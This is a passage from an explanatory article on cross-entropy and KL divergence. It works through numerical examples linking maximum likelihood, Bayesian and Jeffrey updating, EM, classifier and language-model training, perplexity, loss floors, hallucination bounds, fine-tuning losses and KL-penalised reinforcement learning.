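The cross-entropy per draw is 0.2968 nats higher under the uniform model than under the observed frequencies. Tilting the uniform model to match the average removes 0.1974 of this. Removing the other 0.0994 requires a larger family, because we cannot tell from the average alone that 2s were rare. If the family contains every distribution on the three outcomes, the maximum likelihood estimate is the observed frequencies, (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The sample is 52 times as probable under the tilted model as under the uniform one, and 7.3 times as probable under the unrestricted model as under the tilted one. The unrestricted model increases the log-likelihood by 1.99 nats over the tilted model with one extra parameter, so AIC would select it.

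Updating gives the same result from any starting member of the family. Someone who started with probabilities (0.186, 0.307, 0.506) would also move to (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) after learning the average, because tilting a tilted distribution gives another tilt of the original.

At the extremes, the two procedures agree only if the family includes its limits. If all 20 draws had been 3s, the likelihood would keep rising with λ and never reach a maximum, while the update would be (0, 0, 1). Csiszár and Shields therefore add the limits to the family. A missing outcome does not always cause this problem. Ten 2s and ten 3s also average 2.5, so both procedures would still give outcome 1 a probability of 0.116, whereas maximum likelihood without the restriction to this family would give it zero.

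The constraint also has to fix an average rather than bound it. Bavaud states the Pythagorean identity for every convex set of distributions, but an exercise in Tulsiani's *Information and Coding Theory* (2025) shows that this is too general. Suppose a coin's old probability of heads is 75%, and the new one must be at most 50%. The update is then 50%. A distribution with a 25% chance of heads also satisfies the bound. Its divergence from the old distribution is 0.549 nats, but its divergence from the update and the update's divergence from the old distribution add up to only 0.275. For convex sets in general, the first divergence is at least as large as the sum of the other two.

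Because the two methods agree, any algorithm for updating on averages can also find maximum likelihood estimates in exponential families, as Csiszár notes in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*. Iterative proportional fitting is one such algorithm. Suppose 30% of a sample have brown hair and 60% have brown eyes. The algorithm starts from a uniform table, then scales the rows to match the hair colors and the columns to match the eye colors. The cell for brown hair and brown eyes becomes 18%, which is the maximum likelihood estimate if hair and eye color are independent.

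### Where the two procedures part

The choice of family determines which features of the sample the fitted model must match. Suppose a statistician assumes that 1 and 2 are equally likely and fits only the probability of a 3. Maximum likelihood gives (0.15, 0.15, 0.7), with an average of 2.55 instead of 2.5. This is still a tilt of the uniform distribution, but with f equal to 1 for outcome 3 and 0 for the others. It is therefore the update on a different statement, that outcome 3 has probability 0.7.

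The family can also start from a distribution that isn't uniform. If each outcome is one plus the number of successes in two independent trials, the maximum likelihood estimate is (0.0625, 0.375, 0.5625). This has an average of 2.5, but it is a tilt of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) rather than of the uniform distribution. Fitting this model therefore gives the same result as starting with (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) as the old probabilities and updating only on the average.

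Some families do not consist of tilts. Suppose each draw is an item from one of two machines. Machine A produces grades 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), machine B with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and only A's share of the items is unknown. The maximum likelihood estimate of this share is 1/9, which gives the grades probabilities of (0.156, 0.3, 0.544). The fitted model's average grade is therefore 2.39, which doesn't match the sample average, so updating on the sample average gives a different answer.

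Other divergences also have matching families. Gayen and Kumar study similar results for some of them, including the density power divergence. One case of that divergence is the squared distance Σ [p(x) − q(x)]², whose family changes probabilities by equal amounts instead of equal factors. Starting from the uniform distribution, the family's members are (1/3 − λ, 1/3, 1/3 + λ). The distribution closest to uniform with an average of 2.5 is (0.083, 0.333, 0.583), which is also the member closest to the observed frequencies. The agreement between the two minimizations therefore doesn't show that KL divergence is the right measure. KL divergence is special because minimizing it over the second argument maximizes the likelihood.

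Even when the two procedures give the same estimate, they treat sampling error differently. The average of 20 draws has a standard error of about 0.18, and the average of 20,000 draws with the same frequencies has one of about 0.006. Minimum cross-entropy updating takes the average of 2.5 as exact in both cases, so the result doesn't reflect this difference in precision. The maximum likelihood estimate within the exponential family is also the same for both samples, because it depends on the sample only through the average. But the likelihood falls much more steeply on either side of the estimate in the larger sample, and the usual formula gives λ a standard error of 0.32 with 20 draws and 0.01 with 20,000.

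Plain maximum likelihood, however, does not use an old distribution. The unrestricted estimate is (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) whatever the old probabilities were. Updating does use the old probabilities, but not the amount of evidence behind them. Suppose the equal probabilities came from 30,000 earlier draws from the same source, 10,000 of each outcome. The 20 new draws should then make almost no difference, since the average of all the draws is 2.0003. Updating on the new average of 2.5 would still change the probabilities as much as if they had been a guess, and that change is large.

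### Bayes' rule uses both a sample and an old distribution

Let r be any distribution over the hypotheses θ. The posterior from Bayes' rule is the r that minimizes

Σ r(θ)[−ln P(data|θ)] + D(r‖prior).

The first part is the expected surprisal of the data, which is low if r favors hypotheses that fit them well. The second is the divergence from the prior. To find the minimum, replace the prior times the likelihood with the posterior times P(data), which Bayes' rule says are equal. The expression becomes

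D(r‖posterior) − ln P(data).

Since P(data) does not depend on r, the minimum is at the posterior.

In the earlier example, a coin was either fair or double-headed, with a prior of 1/2 on each, and landed heads. The table compares three possible responses, in bits.

| New probability of double-headed | Expected surprisal of the head | Divergence from the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
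| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.082 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An observer who minimized only the expected surprisal would become certain of the maximum likelihood hypothesis, that the coin is double-headed, while one who minimized only the divergence would keep the prior. Minimizing the sum of the two gives the same result as Bayes' rule, a probability of 2/3 that the coin is double-headed. The minimum sum is 0.415 bits, which is the surprisal of a head under the prior.

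Unlike the update on an average, this formula depends on sample size. Each new observation adds to the expected surprisal, while the divergence keeps the same weight. For example, the add-one rule, which comes from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, gives (0.217, 0.130, 0.652) after the 20 draws and (0.200, 0.100, 0.700) after 20,000 draws with the same frequencies. Bavaud writes such results as a weighted average of the prior guess and the observed frequencies. Here the prior guess counts as three observations, which gives it a weight of 13% in the small sample and 0.015% in the large one.

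Zellner (1988) presented Bayes' rule as the best way to process information. His inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and his outputs are a new distribution r and the overall probability of the data. Under his measure of information, the difference between input and output is D(r‖posterior), which is zero only when r is the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

What the difference means for other rules is less clear. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) defines the difference as output minus input. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, define it as input minus output and still get the same positive number. Whether another rule adds or loses information therefore seems to depend on the sign convention.

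Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif also argue that the result depends on the chosen measure of information. If the coin is double-headed, an observer who becomes certain of this after one head is closer to the truth than one who follows Bayes' rule, yet has lost 0.585 bits by their version of the measure. This is a good reason not to treat Zellner's result as an independent proof of Bayes' rule. The formula is still useful because it shows exactly how the rule balances fit to the data against change from the prior.

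Some statisticians change that trade-off by multiplying the expected surprisal by a weight w. With w = 2, one head counts as two, and the probability that the coin is double-headed rises to 4/5. The result equals the prior when w = 0 and approaches maximum likelihood as w grows. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif argue that the data alone cannot show which weight is right.

### Jeffrey's rule reduces prediction errors

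In the example with two machines, suppose a manager thinks that each machine makes half of the items. The predicted probabilities of the three grades are then (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). The observed frequencies are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), and their divergence from the prediction is 0.263 nats.

Jeffrey's rule keeps the manager's old probability that an item came from A given its grade, which is 0.857 for grade 1, 0.5 for grade 2 and 0.143 for grade 3. Averaging these with the observed frequencies as weights gives A's new share:

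0.2 × 0.857 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.143 = 0.321.

If the machines work as before, the manager's prediction for the next batch is (0.261, 0.3, 0.439). The divergence of the observed frequencies from this prediction is only 0.163 nats.

Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proved that Jeffrey's rule never increases this divergence, provided the original prediction gave every outcome a positive probability. Jacobs relied on difficult results about matrices, described the method as a "mathematical bazooka", and asked whether an easier proof existed. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, found one. Let Q be the manager's old joint distribution over machines and grades, P the joint distribution after Jeffrey's rule, and Q′ the one that combines the new shares with the machines' original grade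 probabilities. In terms of the chain rule, the argument is as follows:

1. D(P‖Q) equals the divergence of the observed frequencies from the old prediction, 0.263 nats, because P and Q give each machine the same probability once the grade is known.
2. D(P‖Q′) is no larger than D(P‖Q), because Q′ has the same machine shares as P, and no other shares would bring it closer to P. Here it is 0.198 nats.
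3. The divergence of the observed frequencies from the new prediction is no larger than D(P‖Q′), because ignoring a variable never increases the divergence. Here it is 0.163 nats.

In Jacobs's example, a mostly optimistic teacher expects good marks, but nobody in the class scores above 5 out of 10. Jeffrey's rule lowers the probability of an optimistic mood from 0.5 to 0.249 and the divergence from 1.336 to 1.087 nats. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) reports that the divergence also decreases with multiple pieces of evidence.

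Jacobs contrasts this with a rule named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's rule treats the evidence as a set of weights on the outcomes, and multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the average weight under that hypothesis. The update always increases the average weight under the new prediction, but it can also increase the KL divergence. In one of Jacobs's examples, the divergence starts at 0.238 nats, rises to 0.240 under Pearl's rule, and falls to 0.221 under Jeffrey's. The success of Jeffrey's rule depends on using KL divergence. Jacobs gives a case in which both rules increase the total variation distance, which is based on the absolute differences between probabilities.

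The two rules suit different questions. If all 20 items came from the same unknown machine, the manager should apply Bayes' rule to each item in turn, which multiplies the odds in favor of B by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the items came from both machines, a figure such as 32% makes sense as an estimate of A's share. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) draws a similar distinction for medical tests. Pearl's rule gives the probability that one patient has a disease after a few tests, while Jeffrey's rule estimates how common the disease is from tests on many people.

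But a smaller prediction error does not make 32% a good estimate. Jeffrey's rule would also give 32% for 20,000 items with these frequencies, even though that much data would be strong evidence that the share is close to the maximum likelihood estimate of 11%.

### The EM algorithm alternates between the two

If the manager applies Jeffrey's rule again, with 32% as the old share, the new share is 23%. This would be a mistake if the goal were to update beliefs, because it counts the same 20 items twice. But repeating the rule works well for computing the maximum likelihood estimate, and is a simple case of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm.

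| Round | A's share of the items | D(observed‖predicted), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.321 | 0.163 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| Limit | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Statisticians use EM when part of the data is missing, such as which machine made each item. Each round has two steps, and each step reduces D(P‖Q) or leaves it unchanged. P is a joint distribution over the missing and observed parts that matches the observed frequencies, and Q is a member of the model family.

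- **Expectation step.** Keep Q fixed and choose the P with the smallest D(P‖Q). This is a minimum cross-entropy update of the model on the observed frequencies, and Jeffrey's rule gives the answer. In effect, it fills in the missing data with probabilities.
- **Maximization step.** Keep P fixed and choose the Q with the smallest D(P‖Q). This is maximum likelihood estimation, with the filled-in data treated as if someone had observed them.

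Bavaud points out that updating and maximum likelihood are both special cases of this double minimization. If the model family has only one member, Q is fixed and only P is updated. If no data are missing, P is determined by the data, and the minimization chooses Q by maximum likelihood.

EM is useful because each step is often easy even when maximizing the likelihood directly is hard. In the example, the maximization step only sets A's share to its share in the filled-in data.

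Csiszár proves that the divergence approaches its overall minimum if the set of allowed Ps and the set of allowed Qs are both closed and convex, and the starting model gives a positive probability to every outcome that the family allows. The two machines meet these conditions, since a mixture of two possible shares is another possible share. In practice, the set of models is rarely convex, and EM can then stop at a poor solution. Suppose the data come equally from two bell curves centered at −3 and 3, and EM fits the centers and widths of two curves. If both curves start out identical, each expectation step divides every observation between them in the same proportions, so they stay identical. They end up as one broad curve centered at 0, with a forward KL of 0.46 nats, although the family contains a perfect fit. Csiszár advises running the algorithm several times from different starting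 points.

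## How does cross-entropy train classifiers and language models?

The models so far had few enough parameters to fit by hand or with a short numerical search. A neural network may have billions, so engineers lower its cross-entropy in many small steps instead of solving for the minimum. Each step uses the gradient, which lists how fast the cross-entropy would change as each parameter increases.

### From scores to a loss

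The last layer of a classifier produces one number, or score, for each class. Scores can be negative and need not add up to one, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score z and divides by the total:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose a network sorts photos into cats, dogs and horses, and gives these classes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a photo of a dog.

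| Class | Score | exp(score) | Predicted probability | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 |
| Horse | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The loss is the surprisal of the correct class, −ln 0.245 = 1.41 nats. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to all three would leave the probabilities the same. Softmax exponentially tilts the uniform distribution, with the scores in the exponent.

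Each entry in the last column is the predicted probability minus the target. To see why, let t_i be the target probability of class i. Since ln q_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j) and the targets add up to one, the cross-entropy is

−Σ t_i ln q_i = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ t_i z_i.

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_i is exp(z_i)/Σ_j exp(z_j), which is q_i, and the derivative of the sum in the second term is t_i. The gradient is therefore q_i − t_i.

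Training moves against the gradient. Subtracting the full gradient from the scores in the example would give (1.335, 1.755, −0.090), which would raise the probability of a dog from 24% to 55% and lower the loss to 0.60 nats. In practice, each step changes the network's weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the scores.

If each score is a weighted sum of the photo's features, the gradient for a weight is (q_i − t_i) times the value of its feature. At the minimum, these products average to zero over the training set, so the model's average for each feature and class equals the average in the data. Maximum likelihood in an exponential family has the same property.

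The log loss also gives a strong correction when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, the gradient for that class's score is −0.999. With two classes and squared error, it would be only −0.002, so the network would hardly learn from its worst mistakes. However, the strong correction is harmful if the label is wrong.

### One-hot and soft targets

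A one-hot target gives one class a probability of 1. Its entropy is zero, so the loss equals the KL divergence. No finite scores bring the loss to zero, and training on a single such example would push the scores apart forever.

A soft target divides the probability among several classes. Suppose ten people label a blurry photo, and two choose cat, seven dog and one horse. With the target (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the gradient for the same scores is (0.465, −0.455, −0.010). The loss is 1.31 nats, of which 0.80 is the entropy of the target and 0.51 is KL divergence. The loss is now lowest at finite scores, with the dog's score higher than the cat's by ln (0.7/0.2), or 1.25. Training on the ten labels separately as one-hot targets gives the same average gradient. Soft targets can also come from another model's predictions, as in distillation.

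*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) uses soft targets to speed up the training of language models. In the first phase of training, the model predicts which s tokens (words or pieces of words) come next, but not their order. Each token in the group has a target probability of 1/s. If the tokens are all different, the target's entropy is ln s, so subtracting ln s from the cross-entropy gives the KL divergence. The paper's first formula includes this subtraction, but the paper then drops it because a constant does not affect the gradient.

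### Predicting a text one token at a time

A language model is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. At every position in a text, it uses the tokens so far to give a score to each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of the whole text is the product of these predictions:

q(x₁, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂|x₁) × … × q(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

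The surprisals at each position add up to the surprisal of the whole text, as with Shannon's letters. This sum is the text's negative log-likelihood, so minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation.

Each position has a one-hot target, the token that came next. But similar contexts continue in different ways elsewhere in the training data. Training averages the gradients from all these cases, so the best prediction after "the cat" is a distribution over many tokens.

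Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that language models usually see each text at most once in training. Duplicates aside, the loss on each new batch is therefore a fair estimate of the loss on new text from the same source. This largely avoids the problem that Akaike's criterion corrects, which is that a model fits the data it was trained on better than it fits new data.

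### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token in nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every position, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits "the cat sat" into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The text has a probability of 1/64 and a surprisal of 6 bits, so the average is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4. If another model splits the same text into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the text still has a probability of 1/64, but the perplexity is 2.

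Dividing the total surprisal by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference. The text has 11 characters of one byte each, so both models score 0.55 bits per byte. A loss in nats per token can be converted to bits per byte by dividing it by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token.

Real tokenizers differ enough to change perplexity noticeably. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) scored several families of models on the same 96 web passages. The tokens averaged 4.70 bytes for the Pythia models and 4.92 for the Delphi models. At a loss of 0.5 nats per byte, a Pythia model would have a perplexity of 10.5 and a Delphi model 11.7.

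Comparisons in bits per byte still need care. A 1,024-token context holds more text with some tokenizers than with others. Languages also differ in the number of bytes they use, since a Russian letter usually takes two and an English letter one. Most tokenizers could split a text in more than one way, but the usual score counts only one split, which slightly overstates the text's surprisal.

### Estimating the irreducible loss

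A language model's loss, like any cross-entropy, is entropy plus KL divergence, here both averaged over contexts. The entropy part is called the irreducible loss, or floor. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token, so researchers estimate the floor from the way the loss falls as models grow. For N parameters, the loss often follows a curve of the form

L(N) = E + A/N^η,

where E is the floor. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25 nats per token. Each tenfold increase in size brings half the improvement of the one before. If this continues, the remaining improvements are 0.125 + 0.0625 + …, which add up to 0.25, so the floor is 2.

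The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss were 2.27 instead of 2.25, the same method would put the floor at 2.07.

The Chinchilla law, a widely used formula, adds a similar term for the amount of training data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a version in which only the larger of the two terms counts, so more data would not help a model that is too small. Both versions have the same kind of floor.

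The table shows three floors that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used, all in bits per byte, with the lowest loss they measured in each setting.

| Text | Context available | Estimated floor | Lowest measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | Up to 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
| Web pages from August 2026 | Up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458 (range 0.375 to 0.481) | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |
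| C4, a web collection from 2019 | Up to 1,024 tokens | 0.630 | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) |

If the first estimated floor is right, better models could remove only about 7% of Kimi-K2-Base's loss in that setting. The second row shows the uncertainty more clearly, since better models could remove anywhere from 0% to 22% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss there. The fit even allowed floors above 0.481, but the researchers capped the range at that value because a model had already reached it.

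The C4 floor, an earlier estimate kept for one comparison, is higher than a loss one model has achieved. Either the estimate is too high, or the model had seen some of these old pages in training.

Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, which models jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. When they varied the amount of data, the best-fitting curve had a floor above the loss they measured with the most data, so they fixed the floor at the lowest measured loss.

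An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, gives some information about the floor without extrapolation. Suppose one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling gives each token a probability of 0.5. Whichever token comes next, the two models' average loss is 0.916 nats and the combined loss is 0.693, which is 0.223 lower. Since the combination is also a model, its expected loss can't be below the floor, so at least 0.223 nats of the models' average loss is reducible.

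Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined three 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models that differed only in their random starting points and data order. This lowered the loss on the recent web pages from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte. The reduction is much smaller than the estimated distance to the floor, because combining the models can't reveal errors that all three share.

### Why the floor depends on context and corpus

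Shannon proved that using more of the preceding text never raises the average uncertainty about what comes next. His estimate for English, which counted structure over about eight letters, comes to roughly 2.35 bits per letter. Kimi-K2-Base has a loss of 0.64 bits per byte with up to 512 bytes of context. The texts and alphabets differ, but much of the reduction must come from the longer context.

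*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training models on short AI-written stories and on Wikipedia articles. It describes the part of the next-token entropy that more context can remove as proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. γ was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. By this formula, doubling the context removes about 20% of this removable entropy for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia.

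They use the same exponent to derive how fast the loss falls with more training data:

1. The correlation between tokens n positions apart is roughly proportional to n^(−β).
2. With P training tokens, random error in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). Weaker correlations are lost in this noise, so the longest usable distance is proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
3. A model that uses context only up to that distance has an excess loss proportional to the distance raised to the power −γ, which is P^(−γ/(2β)).

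If β were 1, for example, the exponent for the stories would be about 0.16, and halving the excess loss would take about 70 times as much data. The predicted slopes matched the measured losses well, especially for models with long contexts.

The researchers had to train a model to estimate γ, so the derivation doesn't rely only on counts from the text. It also assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks. The derivation predicts how fast the loss approaches the floor, but not the floor's value. Knowing the exponent could still make estimates of the floor more reliable, because it leaves one less unknown to fit.

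Loss also depends on the corpus. Qwen2.5-72B has a loss of 0.69 bits per byte on C4 and 0.57 on the recent web pages, although both are samples of web text. A floor for one collection is therefore weak evidence about the floor for another.

The floor does not limit how often a model can be right. Majumdar notes that many different programs can meet the same specification. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum", even a perfect model has an expected loss of 1 bit at that point, yet both programs work. Other uncertainty comes from missing information, and more context can reduce it. For example, retrieved company records may contain the answer to a question that a model could otherwise only guess.

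### Low loss and calibration

A model with low cross-entropy should also be well calibrated, at least in simple ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If we multiply the model's probability for each output in some group by s, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to one, we add ln s to the softmax scores of the outputs in that group. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is the model's total probability for the group minus the group's true probability, which is again predicted minus target. If the two differ, a small change in s would lower the loss. A large network should learn most of these corrections, as with the relabeling of a miscalibrated predictor's outputs.

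Measurements support this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the predictions of 45 base models, which have had no training beyond next-token prediction. None reduced the loss on new text by as much as 0.34%, although other corrections might do better. The probability that the Pythia and Qwen models gave their top-ranked token differed from how often that token was correct by an average of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

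### Why calibrated models make false statements

Suppose the training data never mention someone's birthday, and a new text states it. The prediction with the lowest expected loss gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. A date sampled from this prediction is wrong 99.7% of the time. A model that put 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates would make far fewer false statements, but its loss on the stated date would be 10.5 nats.

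Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound on errors. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then use the model as a test of truth, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Half the test cases are true statements from the training distribution and half are random false ones. The argument has three steps:

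1. If the test accepts a share m of the false statements, the model generates those statements with a total probability of at least m, since each has a probability above 1/|E|.
2. If the test rejects a share r of the true cases, a calibrated model also gives rejected statements a total probability of r. At most |V|/|E| of this can belong to true statements, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to false ones.
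3. The model's error rate is therefore at least m + r − |V|/|E|. Since the cases are half true and half false, m + r is twice the error rate of the test.

With a calibration error of δ, the bound is

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

If the data contain no information about a set of birthdays, the test's error rate is about 1/2, no better than chance. Nearly all the birthdays that a calibrated model generates will then be wrong.

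A second bound uses facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the training examples each give a birthday that appears in no other example, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts several terms from this figure, and they matter more when there are fewer examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

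The argument covers arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from patterns. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no similar statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or about facts that tend to appear more than once. Those errors can instead come from a poor model. For example, a model that predicts from only the last two words can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind".

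A model can also avoid false statements by answering only a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The bound implies that such a model must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Later training could make a language model behave more like this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score on them.

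"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

### When a lower loss means a better model

Loss often predicts quality. Peng and colleagues trained two models of 3 billion parameters, one with token groups and one in the standard way. Their final losses were 2.676 and 2.677 nats per token, respectively. They scored 62.4% and 62.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 32.8% and 32.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The token-group model took 247 GPU-hours to train, compared with 443 for the standard model.

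Amram and colleagues compared 50,000 generated jets with 50,000 real ones on five physical properties, such as mass, that the models had not received directly. The match improved steadily as the loss fell.

The relationship can fail to hold when a model attempts a problem many times and a checker picks out a correct answer. Suppose 90% of problems need a common method and 10% need a rare one, and the question does not show which. One model almost always uses the common method and uses the rare one with a probability of one in a million. Another uses the common method 22.5% of the time, the rare one 2.5% of the time, and otherwise produces nonsense.

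| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Success with one attempt | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the common method | 1.06 | 90% | 90% |
| Mostly nonsense | 1.39 | 20.5% | 99% |

The second model has the higher loss, but it does better with 100 attempts because it uses both methods often enough.

Chen and colleagues measure this with what they call the coverage profile. For N attempts, it is the share of answers, drawn from the true distribution p, to which the model q gives less than about 1/N of their true probability:

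Cov_N = P[p(answer)/q(answer) ≥ N].

KL divergence averages ln (p/q), whereas the coverage profile measures only how often p/q is very large. A low coverage profile is good. For N = 100, it is 10% for the first model and zero for the second.

A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage, since Cov_N ≤ D(p‖q)/(ln N − 1) for any N above e. But D is measured over the whole answer and tends to grow with length. If each of 1,000 tokens adds 0.01 nats, the total is 10 nats, and the bound guarantees a coverage failure below 10% only if N is above 10⁴³.

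Maximum likelihood often achieves much better coverage than this bound suggests. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a thousand and does not appear in 1,000 training examples. The fitted model may give it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the coverage failure is only 0.1%. Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, assuming that the family of models contains the true distribution. On each training example that a model fails to cover, its log-likelihood is at least ln N nats lower than the true distribution's. A model that fails to cover many examples is therefore unlikely to have the highest likelihood.

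In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well when the model had a few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor when it had many. Choosing the saved version with the lowest KL divergence therefore gave worse results than using a tournament designed to find good coverage. The task was synthetic, with a known true distribution. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly for ordinary text, so it is unclear how often this happens in large models.

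### Other losses for fine-tuning

After the main training, engineers often fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, usually with the same log loss. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared log loss with other losses of the form (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability of the correct token. As α approaches 0, this formula becomes −ln p, the log loss. With α = 1, it is 1 − p, the linear penalty from the forecasting example.

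The gradient for the correct token's score is −p^α(1 − p), although the paper's lemma gives it the opposite sign. For a correct token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient is −0.99 under the log loss and about −0.01 under the linear loss. At a probability of 0.9, the gradients are −0.10 and −0.09. The linear loss therefore gives little weight to correct tokens with very low probability.

The table gives average scores, as percentages, before and after fine-tuning. In the puzzles, the model has to read words drawn as large letters made of text characters.

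| Model and task | Before | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medicine | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the model already predicted the correct tokens before fine-tuning. The average probability it gave them was around 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. A model that can already solve a problem gains little from copying every unusual phrase in someone else's solution. In the puzzles, nearly every correct token is unlikely at first, so the model learns almost nothing from a loss that ignores unlikely tokens.

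Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers left out all tokens with a probability below 0.2, the log loss did almost as well as the linear loss for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with an average of 32.0. When they included every token, the log loss made the model worse on three of the five mathematics tests.

These results are consistent with Gibbs' inequality, since the tests measure whether answers are correct rather than how accurately the model predicts the way people write them. But the tests don't measure calibration. The linear loss isn't a proper score, so a model trained with it for long enough would become overconfident and lose the calibration that the log loss encourages.

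## How does KL divergence limit changes to an already trained model?

After a language model has learned to predict text, engineers usually train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or a second model gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Chasing reward alone can damage the model's other abilities, so engineers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. They maximize

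average reward − β D(new‖old),

where β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of change.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Let q be the old distribution over answers, p any candidate for the new one, and r(x) the reward for answer x. Define

p\*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the total one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln [p\*(x)/q(x)] + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

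β ln Z − β D(p‖p\*).

Only the second part depends on p, and it is smallest when p = p\*. The best distribution is therefore the old one exponentially tilted by the reward, with λ = 1/β. This makes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty a minimum cross-entropy update with a constraint on the average reward. The engineer chooses β rather than the average reward, but each β determines that average.

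Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| β | New probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward | D(new‖old), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) | 1.03 | 0.084 |
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.35 | 0.323 |
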